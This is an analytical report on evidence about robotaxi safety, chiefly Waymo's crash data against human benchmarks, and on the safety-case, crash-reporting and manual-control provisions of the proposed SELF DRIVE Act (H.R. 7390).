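Waymo's 26 crashes are easy to verify because they come from federal reports that anyone can download. The 240 is an estimate that depends on which human drivers the analyst chooses and how the analyst treats crashes those drivers never report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, made different choices and compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers across the whole urbanized area around each city. The table shows the study's injury-crash rates beside Waymo's latest ones.

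| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars (Waymo, to June 2026) | Human drivers (Waymo) | Waymo's cars (IIHS, 2021–2024) | Human drivers (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |

The human crash rate for San Francisco is five times as high in Waymo's calculation as in the IIHS study. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and its weighting toward busy districts probably explains much of the rest. A benchmark that includes quiet suburbs makes human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where robotaxis operate. Neither method is obviously wrong, and robotaxis have a much lower crash rate than human drivers under both. But the IIHS figures give a 76% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes,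 so the 89% in Farrah's testimony shouldn't be treated as a precise measurement.

#### The IIHS study

Until 2025, NHTSA required AV companies to report any physical contact, however slight, while people often don't report even real crashes. Teoh and colleagues adjusted for this mismatch by removing trivial crashes from the companies' total rather than adding unreported ones to the human total. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then discarded about a quarter of those, such as crashes in parking garages or with a person driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 to the police, even counting doubtful cases. A Waymo with no human driver was involved in 64 of the 159.

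Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Austin showed no improvement, but Waymo had only two qualifying crashes there.

The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on judgment. They checked their judgments against the records and found signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable and 16% of those they had not. They concluded that, if anything, they had counted too many crashes against Waymo.

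The IIHS study deserves particular weight because insurers fund IIHS. Cruz told the hearing that "some insurance interests" resist national standards because safer roads threaten a business built on high premiums. Yet the study is the strongest independent support for his claim about safety. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but added that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

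#### Insurance claims

Peña also cited a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. It covered Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles and counted insurance claims instead of police reports. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Waymo's cars are new and well equipped, so the study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%.

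That second comparison helps rule out newer cars as the reason for Waymo's advantage. Claims data can also include crashes that nobody reported to the police. But the study counts claims by third parties, which depend partly on who was to blame, so it measures something narrower than how often people get hurt. Waymo was also a partner in the research.

#### What the comparisons leave out

The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. It is the right standard for judging whether Waymo improves on current conditions, but beating it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. The data also exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

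Waymo's cars also carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), so there is often nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 25 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with people aboard. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell too, by 82%.

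Empty miles also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warned could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out its gains. This understates its case, because if its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive about five and a half times as many miles as the car trips they replace before injuries rose. That calculation doesn't apply to rides that replace a walk or a bus trip, because they put an extra car on the road.

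The biggest gap in the evidence is data on other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but had no mileage data to calculate a rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The claim that AVs crash less is well supported for Waymo, but these studies provide no evidence about Tesla's Robotaxi service or driverless trucks.

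### How little 200 million miles proves about deaths

Cruz's argument is about lives, but the data on deaths are much thinner than the data on injuries. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving would produce about 2.2 deaths in the nearly 200 million miles that Peña cited. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would have an e^−2.2, or about 11%, chance of covering 200 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.1 deaths over that distance and have a 33% chance of none. A record of zero deaths or one death could easily come from either fleet.

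By the same arithmetic, a company's cars would have to drive about 270 million miles without a single death to establish with 95% confidence that they have a lower death rate than the national average. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles.

The national rate allows only a rough comparison, because it includes rural highways and counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts crashes in which its cars were involved. The IIHS data allow a closer one. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would produce 4 or 5 fatal crashes, and Waymo's present total mileage would produce about 6. With numbers that small, only a very large difference would begin to show. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal AV crash in the federal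 reports through 2024, when Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test for deaths separately, and it combines them with serious injuries.

Indirect evidence suggests there would be fewer deaths. Fewer serious injuries and airbag deployments usually mean fewer fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have handled them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a company's simulation of its own product and can't replace data from real driving.

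Farrah cited much bolder projections. In one, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress estimated that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with AVs would have prevented 411 deaths from 2020 to 2022, and that replacing 13% would have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers would have prevented only about three times as many deaths. This suggests that the model replaces the most dangerous drivers first, whereas in practice robotaxis replace whoever wants a ride.

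### Failures that crash rates miss

Senators who questioned the industry's safety claims mostly cited specific incidents, such as Waymo's repeated failure to yield to school buses in Austin. Cruz himself asked Peña how Waymo would protect the children, according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*.

Crash statistics omit cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone. Drivers must stop for the bus because a child may be crossing, so two dozen violations without an injury could reflect luck as much as skill. Judging this record fairly would require knowing how often human drivers in Austin do the same thing per mile. Even so, the repeated violations are a bad sign, because every car in the fleet may share the flaw.

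In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a Santa Monica school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* (Madden, 2026) reported that Peña told senators Waymo's internal analysis showed its system "would have reacted faster" than an attentive human driver. That may be true, but the comparison relies on Waymo's own model of a hypothetical driver. It also leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly near a school. Unlike the school bus violations, this collision is included in the injury data, as one of roughly 180 crashes.

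A power outage in San Francisco stranded Waymo's cars in December 2025. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Smith explained that Waymo had designed its cars to cope with individual traffic signals going dark, but not with a wider failure. When many went dark together, the cars' requests for help overwhelmed the company's remote staff. A federal advisory committee on which Smith served had warned a year earlier about AVs at dead signals during outages. Smith also pointed out that the emergency was small, affecting one part of one city, with only a couple of thousand AVs operating. An earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse, and it might come when AVs were far more common.

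Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so the total number of errors varies little from day to day. But a fleet that runs the same software and depends on the same phone network can fail all at once. An average crash rate over 271 million miles is little help in estimating the risk of such a failure, because most of those miles were driven on ordinary days.

Smith drew a similar lesson from the Cruise crash. He had assumed that every company would respond by making sure its cars could detect something underneath them. Then Waymo's cars killed a cat and later a dog, in circumstances that suggested to him that Waymo hadn't done this. He wrote that next time the victims "could be human children."

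More incidents followed the hearing. In early March 2026, a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to an unofficial repost of an article from The Verge. The article noted that such delays rarely show up in the data companies must send to the federal government. In October, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars had tripled in Los Angeles. The fleet had grown even faster, so the crash rate per mile fell, and most of the crashes were minor.

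The Los Angeles figures illustrate why Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a viral video. He is right about ordinary crashes, where a single dramatic case proves very little. But that data contains almost no information about school buses, blackouts and blocked ambulances, so they need separate evidence.

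### Would a federal law save lives?

Cruz's conclusion would depend on how much faster AVs would spread under a federal law, even if every AV were as safe as a Waymo. Waymo has grown quickly without one. Its driverless mileage more than doubled in the nine months after September 2025. According to its blog, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026 and was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Hubbard reported that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, close to the national figure of 400,000 that Peña gave at the start of the year.

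Growth might have been even faster with national rules, and smaller companies may depend on such rules more than larger ones do. But in states that don't yet allow driverless service, a federal law would speed growth only if it overrode the state's rules.

In an update covering 170 million miles, Waymo calculated that its cars, then driving more than 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a federal law that doubled the mileage overnight would have prevented roughly 45 more such crashes in a year. That benefit is worthwhile but small in a country where about 100 people die on the roads every day. The strong case for acting quickly is therefore about the long run. If AVs eventually do a large share of the driving, reaching that point five years sooner could save a great many lives.

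Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that supports this reasoning. RAND's model showed that deploying AVs when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better system. RAND assumed that the cars would already be safer than human drivers when they arrived, which a government would have to establish for each company. It can't take this for granted, since Cruise admitted in 2024 to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation of its 2023 crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. A crash like that can also slow the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues blamed the Uber and Cruise crashes for reducing public confidence and ending both companies' programs.

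Cruz's evidence supports letting companies with a safety record like Waymo's expand, but it does not show that overriding state law is the right way to do it. A national law that sped up every company's expansion equally, whatever its safety record, could save fewer lives than intended.

### The race with China

Peña's second argument for acting quickly was that the United States is in a race with Chinese companies for a trillion-dollar industry. He said Waymo's nearest rivals by fleet size are all Chinese, and that without American leadership on a national framework, they would "set the safety and technical standards for the rest of the world". Cruz also warned that innovation would move elsewhere if Congress failed to act.

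Farrah said that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs about 1,700 vehicles, Pony.ai provides more than 26,000 rides a week, and WeRide has permits in five countries. More than 50 Chinese cities are testing AVs, and the national government had issued 16,000 test licenses by August 2024. Chinese companies are expanding in, or considering entering, Singapore, the Gulf states, Germany and the United Kingdom. Farrah also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that China's robotaxi market would grow from $54 million in 2025 to $47 billion in 2035.

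Although these numbers show a serious competitor, they aren't evidence that the United States is falling behind. Waymo was providing about 15 times as many rides a week as Pony.ai, and it had built that lead under state law.

Peña himself noted that a Commerce Department regulation, the Connected Vehicle rule, would ban Chinese self-driving software in the United States starting in 2026. Chinese companies therefore will not take over the American market while Congress deliberates, and the competition is for other countries' markets, where each government sets its own conditions. Waymo is already planning services in London, Munich and Singapore, but a US law would not license its cars there.

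Smith wrote that he did not understand why preemption had come up in connection with China, since Congress can override the law of Texas or California but not the law of China. He added that under current Chinese law, a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run cars without a safety driver. If so, China also has a patchwork, by city rather than by state, and its companies have grown despite it.

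The comparison is not exact, because Chinese companies have support from national and local governments, as Farrah stressed, and a Chinese city official has more reason than a state legislator in Albany to cooperate with a national priority. But this suggests that government backing, more than uniform rules, explains China's progress. Smith similarly said that the American industry is flourishing because of basic research the federal government paid for decades ago.

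The most plausible version of Peña's argument is that governments new to AVs may copy existing rules, and a detailed American law would give them a set to copy. Peña did not explain how this would happen or name a country that was waiting for such a law. Regulators would also be less likely to copy a law they considered weak.

Waymo's supply chain complicates its position, because Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds one of its robotaxi models. In written testimony, Peña does not name the carmakers that Waymo buys from, but says the company designs its self-driving hardware and software in the United States and installs them at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. That reasonably answers the worry that a foreign government might control the software, but it does less to meet Cruz's hope that American workers will build the vehicles. Waymo has since begun testing its system in a Hyundai,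 with a specialist aboard.

### Job forecasts

Cruz said that AVs "won't kill jobs" and would ultimately create them. Peña and Farrah both cited an estimate that every 1,000 AVs require 190 workers, of whom 95 develop and build the vehicles, 30 distribute them and 65 maintain, upgrade and repair them. The consulting firm Steer produced the estimate for Chamber of Progress. Farrah also cited a forecast of more than three million new jobs by 2035, from a study of autonomous delivery that Steer did for Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company that belongs to his association.

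The estimate of 190 jobs includes the people who would work on AVs but not those AVs would replace. A thousand ordinary taxis need at least a thousand drivers, as well as people to build and repair the cars, so replacing them with AVs could cause a large net loss of jobs. At the hearing, Senator Markey objected that robotaxis undermine taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

A study funded by the Department of Transportation is more useful because it modeled the effects on the whole economy. It found that self-driving trucks could raise total US employment by up to 35,000 jobs a year on average, and that most adoption scenarios would not lead to layoffs of existing truckers. The gain comes largely from cheaper freight, so the new jobs may be in other industries and places, and may do little for drivers who lose work. The Teamsters have not accepted this argument.

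## What a national framework would require: safety cases, crash data and vehicle controls

In his testimony for Waymo, Peña asked Congress for a law that would require every manufacturer to document a safety case, would create a national repository of crash and mileage data, and would drop the requirement for steering wheels and pedals in vehicles built only for autonomous use. He also endorsed the AV Accessibility Act, a separate bill on access for people with disabilities.

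Farrah's trade association made the same requests and several more. It wanted the law to let developers carry paying passengers and freight while testing vehicles that don't meet the federal standards, and to let manufacturers disable a steering wheel while the software drives. It also proposed cybersecurity and privacy plans, a voluntary federal demonstration program, and rules for driverless trucks.

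Tesla's requests were more general. Moravy urged Congress to enact a national framework and to modernize standards that predate electric drivetrains, automated driving and over-the-air updates. He didn't mention safety cases or a data repository in his testimony.

The companies' circumstances help explain the difference. Waymo already writes safety cases and publishes its mileage, so a law requiring both would add little work for Waymo but more for competitors that do neither. Tesla has more to gain from changes to the vehicle standards, because its Cybercab robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In September, Bode (2026) reported on the technology blog Techdirt that NHTSA was investigating whether the Cybercabs in Austin complied with those standards. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks manual controls, had applied for and received an exemption.

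The day after the Senate hearing, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would grant much of what the industry wanted.

| Proposal | Waymo | Trade association | Tesla | H.R. 7390 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety case | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes; NHTSA sees it on request |
| National data repository | Yes | Yes, with a minimum damage threshold | Not mentioned | Yes |
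| No mandatory manual controls | Yes | Yes | General request for modernized standards | Yes |
| AV Accessibility Act | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Paid service during testing | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, if NHTSA authorizes it |
| Disabling controls while the system drives | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Cybersecurity plan | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
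| Privacy plan | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Special rules for driverless trucks | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not included |

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough, an argument for why the claim holds, and evidence for each step. It applies only to a stated use in stated conditions, so one written for robotaxis in Phoenix would not cover the same cars in a Boston winter.

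Suppose a company claims that its car stops for school buses whenever the law requires. To support that claim, the company would break it into parts it can check separately.

| What has to be true | Possible evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors recognize a stopped school bus and its signals | Detection rates on recordings of local buses in daylight, darkness and rain | A bus with a lighting pattern that the recordings didn't include |
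| The software applies the right rule | Tests against each state's law, including the rules for divided roads | A different rule in the next state |
| The car stops in time and stays stopped | Track tests and simulations at different speeds | A car that treats the bus as parked and drives around it |
| Remote assistants don't send the car past the bus | Training records and reviews of their instructions | An assistant who can't see the bus's stop sign on the video |

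The company must also set acceptance criteria, which define how much evidence is enough. If its cars meet 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (With no failures in n attempts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) At that rate, a fleet that meets 100 stopped buses every school day could still commit about 18 violations in a 180-day school year. To be equally confident of no more than about one violation a year, the company would need 54,000 encounters without a violation.

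Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses in Austin should prompt a review of such an argument. A thorough review would include collecting new data on the buses, as Waymo said it was doing, and would also establish which step had failed and whether other claims depended on the same mistake. If the software misread a bus's flashing lights, for example, engineers would want to recheck how it handles fire engines. Smith made this point more generally when he told the committee that "one unforeseen risk points to many more foreseeable risks".

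### How Waymo approves its own cars

Waymo uses 12 methods to judge whether its system is ready for a particular place and amount of driving. Some, such as risk management, are common in engineering, and Waymo developed others for automated driving. The methods draw on simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. Waymo then uses the safety case to test the assumptions behind the methods and the credibility of their evidence.

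Three groups of employees take part in the decision. The leaders of the 12 methods compare the results with Waymo's acceptance criteria and report to a steering committee of senior managers. The committee combines the reports and makes a recommendation to the Waymo Safety Board, which consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the company's two chief executives. According to Peña, Waymo does not release a software update or decide to expand its fleet or territory without this review.

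Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its approach. TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's safety case program follows an industry group's best practices and ISO 15026, an international standard for building this kind of argument. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo builds its safety cases properly, but it does not establish that the conclusion of each one is right.

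This process is more demanding than any federal rule now requires, but Waymo's own executives set the acceptance criteria and make the final decision, and they have a commercial interest in expanding. If every software update went through the review, so did the versions in use when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo overlooked the problem in its safety case or accepted some risk of it, because the company has not published the full document.

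### Safety cases, performance standards and government approval

Congress could instead regulate driving software through performance standards, which are government-set tests that every vehicle must pass. For instance, NHTSA might require a car approaching a school bus at 35 miles per hour to stop at least 20 feet away. The manufacturer would certify compliance, as it does for brakes, and NHTSA could buy a car to check.

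A stricter approach is government approval before sale, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for aircraft. California similarly reviews safety cases before deployment.

Each approach has weaknesses. Anyone can repeat a performance test, but software can pass a fixed set of tests and still fail in slightly different situations. The tests also take years to write. Approval can stop a dangerous vehicle before it reaches the road, but it is slow and requires officials who understand the technology. A safety case can fit very different vehicles and cover situations that no standard test includes, but its value depends on the honesty and skill of the people who write it, and on whether anyone who could find its errors reads it.

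Regulators can combine these tools, as California has. Peña told the committee that other industries, including aerospace, nuclear power and rail, use safety cases "as a basis for certification". Under certification, someone outside the company decides whether the safety case is good enough. Waymo's proposal would require companies to make a safety case, but it doesn't mention anyone to approve it.

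Moravy also cited aviation as a model, crediting the FAA with giving American aircraft makers the framework they needed to lead the world. He said Congress had the same opportunity with road vehicles. Approving aircraft designs before sale is a central part of the FAA's job, but Moravy did not ask for NHTSA to do the same for cars.

### The safety case in H.R. 7390

The House bill would make it illegal to sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless the manufacturer had developed a safety case. The document would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would include:

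- a description of the hardware and software, including sensors, braking, steering and backup systems
- the operational design domain and how the system performs each part of the driving task within it
- the engineering methods and hazard analyses
- the results, and the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used to judge them
- how the system anticipates and responds to crashes
- any lights or digital messages that warn other road users when the vehicle makes an emergency stop
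- how the vehicle meets a list of "competencies".

The competencies include driving within the operational design domain and recognizing its limits. A system must be able to respond appropriately to pedestrians, cyclists, emergency vehicles and school buses, and comply with state and local traffic law. A Level 3 system must give the person enough time to take over, while Level 4 and 5 systems must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by themselves. The last item is a cybersecurity plan.

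The bill sets no numerical threshold for any of this. It doesn't define "unreasonable" or require a comparison with human drivers, and the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria. The competencies describe what a system "can" do, without specifying how reliably. A manufacturer could argue that a car that stops for 99 out of 100 school buses meets the requirement, because it can stop for school buses.

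NHTSA could make the competencies stricter. The bill would allow the agency to define or modify them through safety standards and to specify the contents of a safety case, but would not require it to do either. It would require NHTSA to issue a standard by September 30, 2027, that obliges manufacturers to complete a safety case for each version of their system and provide it when the agency asks. If NHTSA missed the deadline, it would have to explain why to Congress. Manufacturers that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

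Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says a safety-case standard would be "very different from any of its predecessors". Existing law requires safety standards to be objective, which is straightforward when NHTSA measures a stopping distance. The agency could also check objectively whether a safety case contains a hazard analysis. But the quality of that analysis is a matter of judgment, which a manufacturer could challenge in court.

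The bill also cites the wrong paragraph when it defines the required competencies. It refers to "paragraph (5)", which orders a report to Congress, but the competencies are in paragraph (4). The error probably arose because the U.S. House's January discussion draft had a paragraph of optional contents before the competencies, and removing it changed the numbering. The loss of that paragraph matters more than the wrong reference, which Congress could easily correct and a court would probably read as intended.

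### Checklists and living documents

Under the deleted paragraph, a manufacturer could keep its safety case current by explaining how it checks software changes before release, monitors vehicles in service, investigates near misses, and uses what it learns to improve the system. These elements were optional in the draft, and they remained optional when Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, proposed restoring them in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated February 8.

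Smith considers those elements essential. He told senators that safety "is a marriage, not a wedding", and that a safety case must be "robustly interrogated and routinely updated". He pointed out that vehicles stay on the road for decades and may outlast the standards they met when new, and even the companies that built them. A safety case that was accurate at launch could become misleading as roads and traffic laws change, even if the software stays the same.

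The bill would partly meet his demand by requiring a safety case for each "version" of a system, but it doesn't define the word. Companies would have to reexamine their safety cases often if every software update counts as a version, but if only major releases count, the software could change considerably under the same safety case. Either way, a series of failures on the road, such as those in Austin, would not require the company to revise its safety case. NHTSA could still investigate the failures and order a recall, as it can now.

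Cantwell said companies might offer reassurance that a safety case is a living document, but her experience with aviation had convinced her that "we cannot just rely on a checklist". She later said that Boeing may not have understood software as well as it should have. She didn't spell out the parallel, but software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after the FAA had left much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. Those crashes happened under a system that required government approval, and a system without it offers even less protection.

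Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, made the harshest criticism, telling the House subcommittee in January that a safety case was a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". His first two points apply equally to the bill as introduced. The third is too strong, because NHTSA could demand every safety case on the first day, without waiting for a crash. However, the agency wouldn't have to request or read any of them. The public would have no right to see them, although Farrah's association lists publishing safety evaluation reports among its own principles.

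In a letter to the committee, Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit product-testing organization, objected to companies that "grade their own homework". It called for independent verification of their claims, and for enforceable standards even in a framework based mainly on safety cases. One possibility is a "vision test" of how well a vehicle detects what is around it. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 79% supported such a test, and two-thirds thought safety standards should be stricter for self-driving vehicles than for ordinary cars. The survey is good evidence of what would reassure people, but it can't show which test would predict safe driving.

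The National Consumers League (2026), an advocacy group, was more favorable to a national framework. It said it believed in the technology's promise and supported a federal system to ensure that automated driving is safe. Its conditions were compliance with safety standards, access to the courts, a continuing role for the states and attention to displaced workers.

Supporters of the bill can answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good performance standards. In *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026) spoke for the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most major carmakers, and said the data repository would inform future performance rules for AVs "that are needed". The bill would also require NHTSA to recommend new standards to Congress within four years. This order is sensible, but the bill sets a deadline only for the recommendations and would not require NHTSA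 to adopt any standard for how well the systems drive.

Even a safety case that nobody approves could be useful. After a serious crash, investigators could compare the company's claims with what its vehicle did, and a company that had ignored an obvious hazard would have trouble explaining why. That gives companies a reason to be careful. But an unapproved safety case helps mainly after something has gone wrong, and the critics want someone to find the errors beforehand.

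### Crash reports and mileage

H.R. 7390 would replace NHTSA's current crash-reporting order for automated driving systems with a permanent requirement in law. This would make the reporting requirement more stable. Brooks noted that NHTSA often modifies the current order and could revoke it at any time.

NHTSA would have to issue a rule creating a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository by September 30, 2026, less than eight months after the bill's introduction. Companies would have to report crashes in which someone died or went to the hospital from the scene, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The requirement would apply if the driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a company would still have to report a crash if the system switched off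 just before impact.

Each crash report would include the time, location, vehicles, injuries and a summary of the crash. It would be due 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the company learned of it, whichever was later. State regulators would have access to the data, and the public would see it after NHTSA removed confidential business information.

Brooks objected that this would produce less information than NHTSA collects now. The January draft had also covered any crash with a police report. The introduced bill omitted that category, and the Bilirakis substitute would restore it. The omission would make it harder to compare AVs with human drivers, because most data on human drivers come from police reports. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison, 43 of the 64 Waymo crashes caused only property damage. Under the introduced bill, such a crash would be covered only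 if it also involved a tow, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user.

The bill would require every company to report each quarter how many miles its vehicles drove with the self-driving system engaged, and how many of those miles were in paid service. This would be an improvement, because it would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

The proposed totals would still be too crude for a good comparison. Crash rates vary greatly from city to city, but the bill doesn't require mileage by city or state. It also doesn't separate miles with a human supervisor on board from miles without one, though Waymo's own analysis does. A company could therefore have a low average crash rate because its employees prevented crashes, or because it drove mostly on quiet roads.

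The mileage requirement would also end five years after NHTSA issued the rule. Waymo might have driven billions of miles by then, but a company driving 10 million miles a year would have reported only 50 million, far too few to show whether its death rate was below the national average. New companies and new types of vehicle may appear after the requirement ends. Crash reports would continue, but without mileage data they would again be hard to interpret.

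Consumer Reports and Brooks both wanted companies to report more than crashes. Consumer Reports listed near misses, hard braking, evasive steering and "disengagements", when the automated system stops driving. It would let companies keep trade secrets confidential, but not safety data or embarrassing incidents. Brooks favored another House proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, which would put the current order into law, extend reporting to some incidents without a crash, and continue to cover Level 2 systems.

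Farrah proposed a narrower repository containing only "material and relevant data", with a meaningful damage threshold and strict confidentiality. There is a reasonable argument for excluding trivial events. The Insurance Institute's researchers found that they make fair comparisons harder, and a car that brakes hard may be avoiding a crash that a worse driver would have had.

A repository limited to damaging crashes would omit failures such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. Congress could require reports of a few events like these without requiring a report of every hard stop. California already collects data on stalled vehicles.

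### Cars without steering wheels

Many federal safety standards were written for cars with human drivers. H.R. 7390 would prevent NHTSA from requiring manual controls, or other equipment intended only for a human driver, in a vehicle that software always drives. Vehicles that carry people would need a way for an occupant to order a safe stop and then get out. Vehicles that carry only goods would not need a stop control.

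The industry argues that removing the controls would allow better designs. Farrah said it would allow greater accessibility, and a steering wheel that no one may use adds little to safety. NHTSA has since begun to pursue part of this change through its own rules, proposing in June 2026 to drop brake pedal requirements, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

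Consumer Reports accepted that some vehicles don't need manual controls, but wanted tighter conditions. It would limit exemptions to equipment that automation fully replaces, which is close to the bill's wording. It would also require safety evidence and a public NHTSA process before each exemption. The bill would exempt all qualifying vehicles at once, with no separate review of each design.

The safe-stop requirement also doesn't specify where the car must stop. The bill defines the result as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, but many of the Waymo cars that obstructed traffic during the San Francisco blackout had come to a stable stop. Smith told senators that local first responders sometimes have to move stuck AVs themselves. A firefighter can drive a stalled car out of the way if it has a steering wheel and pedals. Otherwise, someone must tow it or reach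 the company, and the bill doesn't require any other way for emergency crews to move it.

Two other sections would help companies that build unconventional vehicles. Federal law bars manufacturers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment after a vehicle's first sale. The bill would let a manufacturer temporarily disable the driver's controls while the automated system is driving, provided it had met the safety case requirement. The manufacturer could then prevent a passenger from steering the car by grabbing the wheel.

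Under current law, certain established manufacturers may use public roads to test vehicles that don't meet federal standards, if they agree not to sell the vehicles afterward. H.R. 7390 would extend this exemption to AV developers and parts makers, and let NHTSA authorize limited paid service during the tests. The agency would have to set limits that prevent "de facto deployment of non-compliant motor vehicles". These could include caps on the number of vehicles, mileage, revenue or time. The bill sets no maximum, so NHTSA would decide where a large test becomes an ordinary taxi service.

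The bill's final section would have the Commerce Department review its rule against Chinese software and hardware in connected vehicles and brief Congress on the results.

### The Level 2 objection

Because H.R. 7390 starts at Level 3, a company would not need a safety case for a system that a person must supervise. Brooks's main argument to the House subcommittee against this loophole was that Level 2 cars had been involved in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined.

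The comparison shows where most of the harm has occurred, but it is weak evidence of which technology is more dangerous per mile. Farrah testified that driver-assistance technology is in tens of millions of vehicles, while AV fleets number in the thousands. Still, a law meant to reduce deaths from automation would leave out the systems that account for most of them.

Brooks also pointed out that Levels 2 and 3 depend on a person who can take control within seconds. H.R. 7390 would require a Level 3 system to communicate its status clearly and give the person enough time to respond. It would require nothing comparable at Level 2, on the assumption that the driver is already watching the road. Drivers often are not, so Brooks wanted Level 2 systems to have effective driver monitoring.

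Since the manufacturer assigns the level, the bill could also make the Level 2 label more attractive. A company could sell a system that does nearly all the driving, call it Level 2 and avoid writing a safety case, as long as it told customers to supervise. It couldn't do this with a robotaxi that has no driver, so the concern applies mainly to cars that people own.

The industry answers that driver assistance and autonomous driving are different products. Farrah stressed the distinction at length, and his association defines AVs as Levels 4 and 5. Moravy connected the two more closely, describing Tesla's unsupervised system as an evolution of its supervised one. He cited the supervised system's record of 5.1 million miles between major collisions, against a US average of 699,000. If that record is evidence that the unsupervised system is safe, as he suggested, regulators have good reason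 to examine it. Two senators asked NHTSA to do so in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

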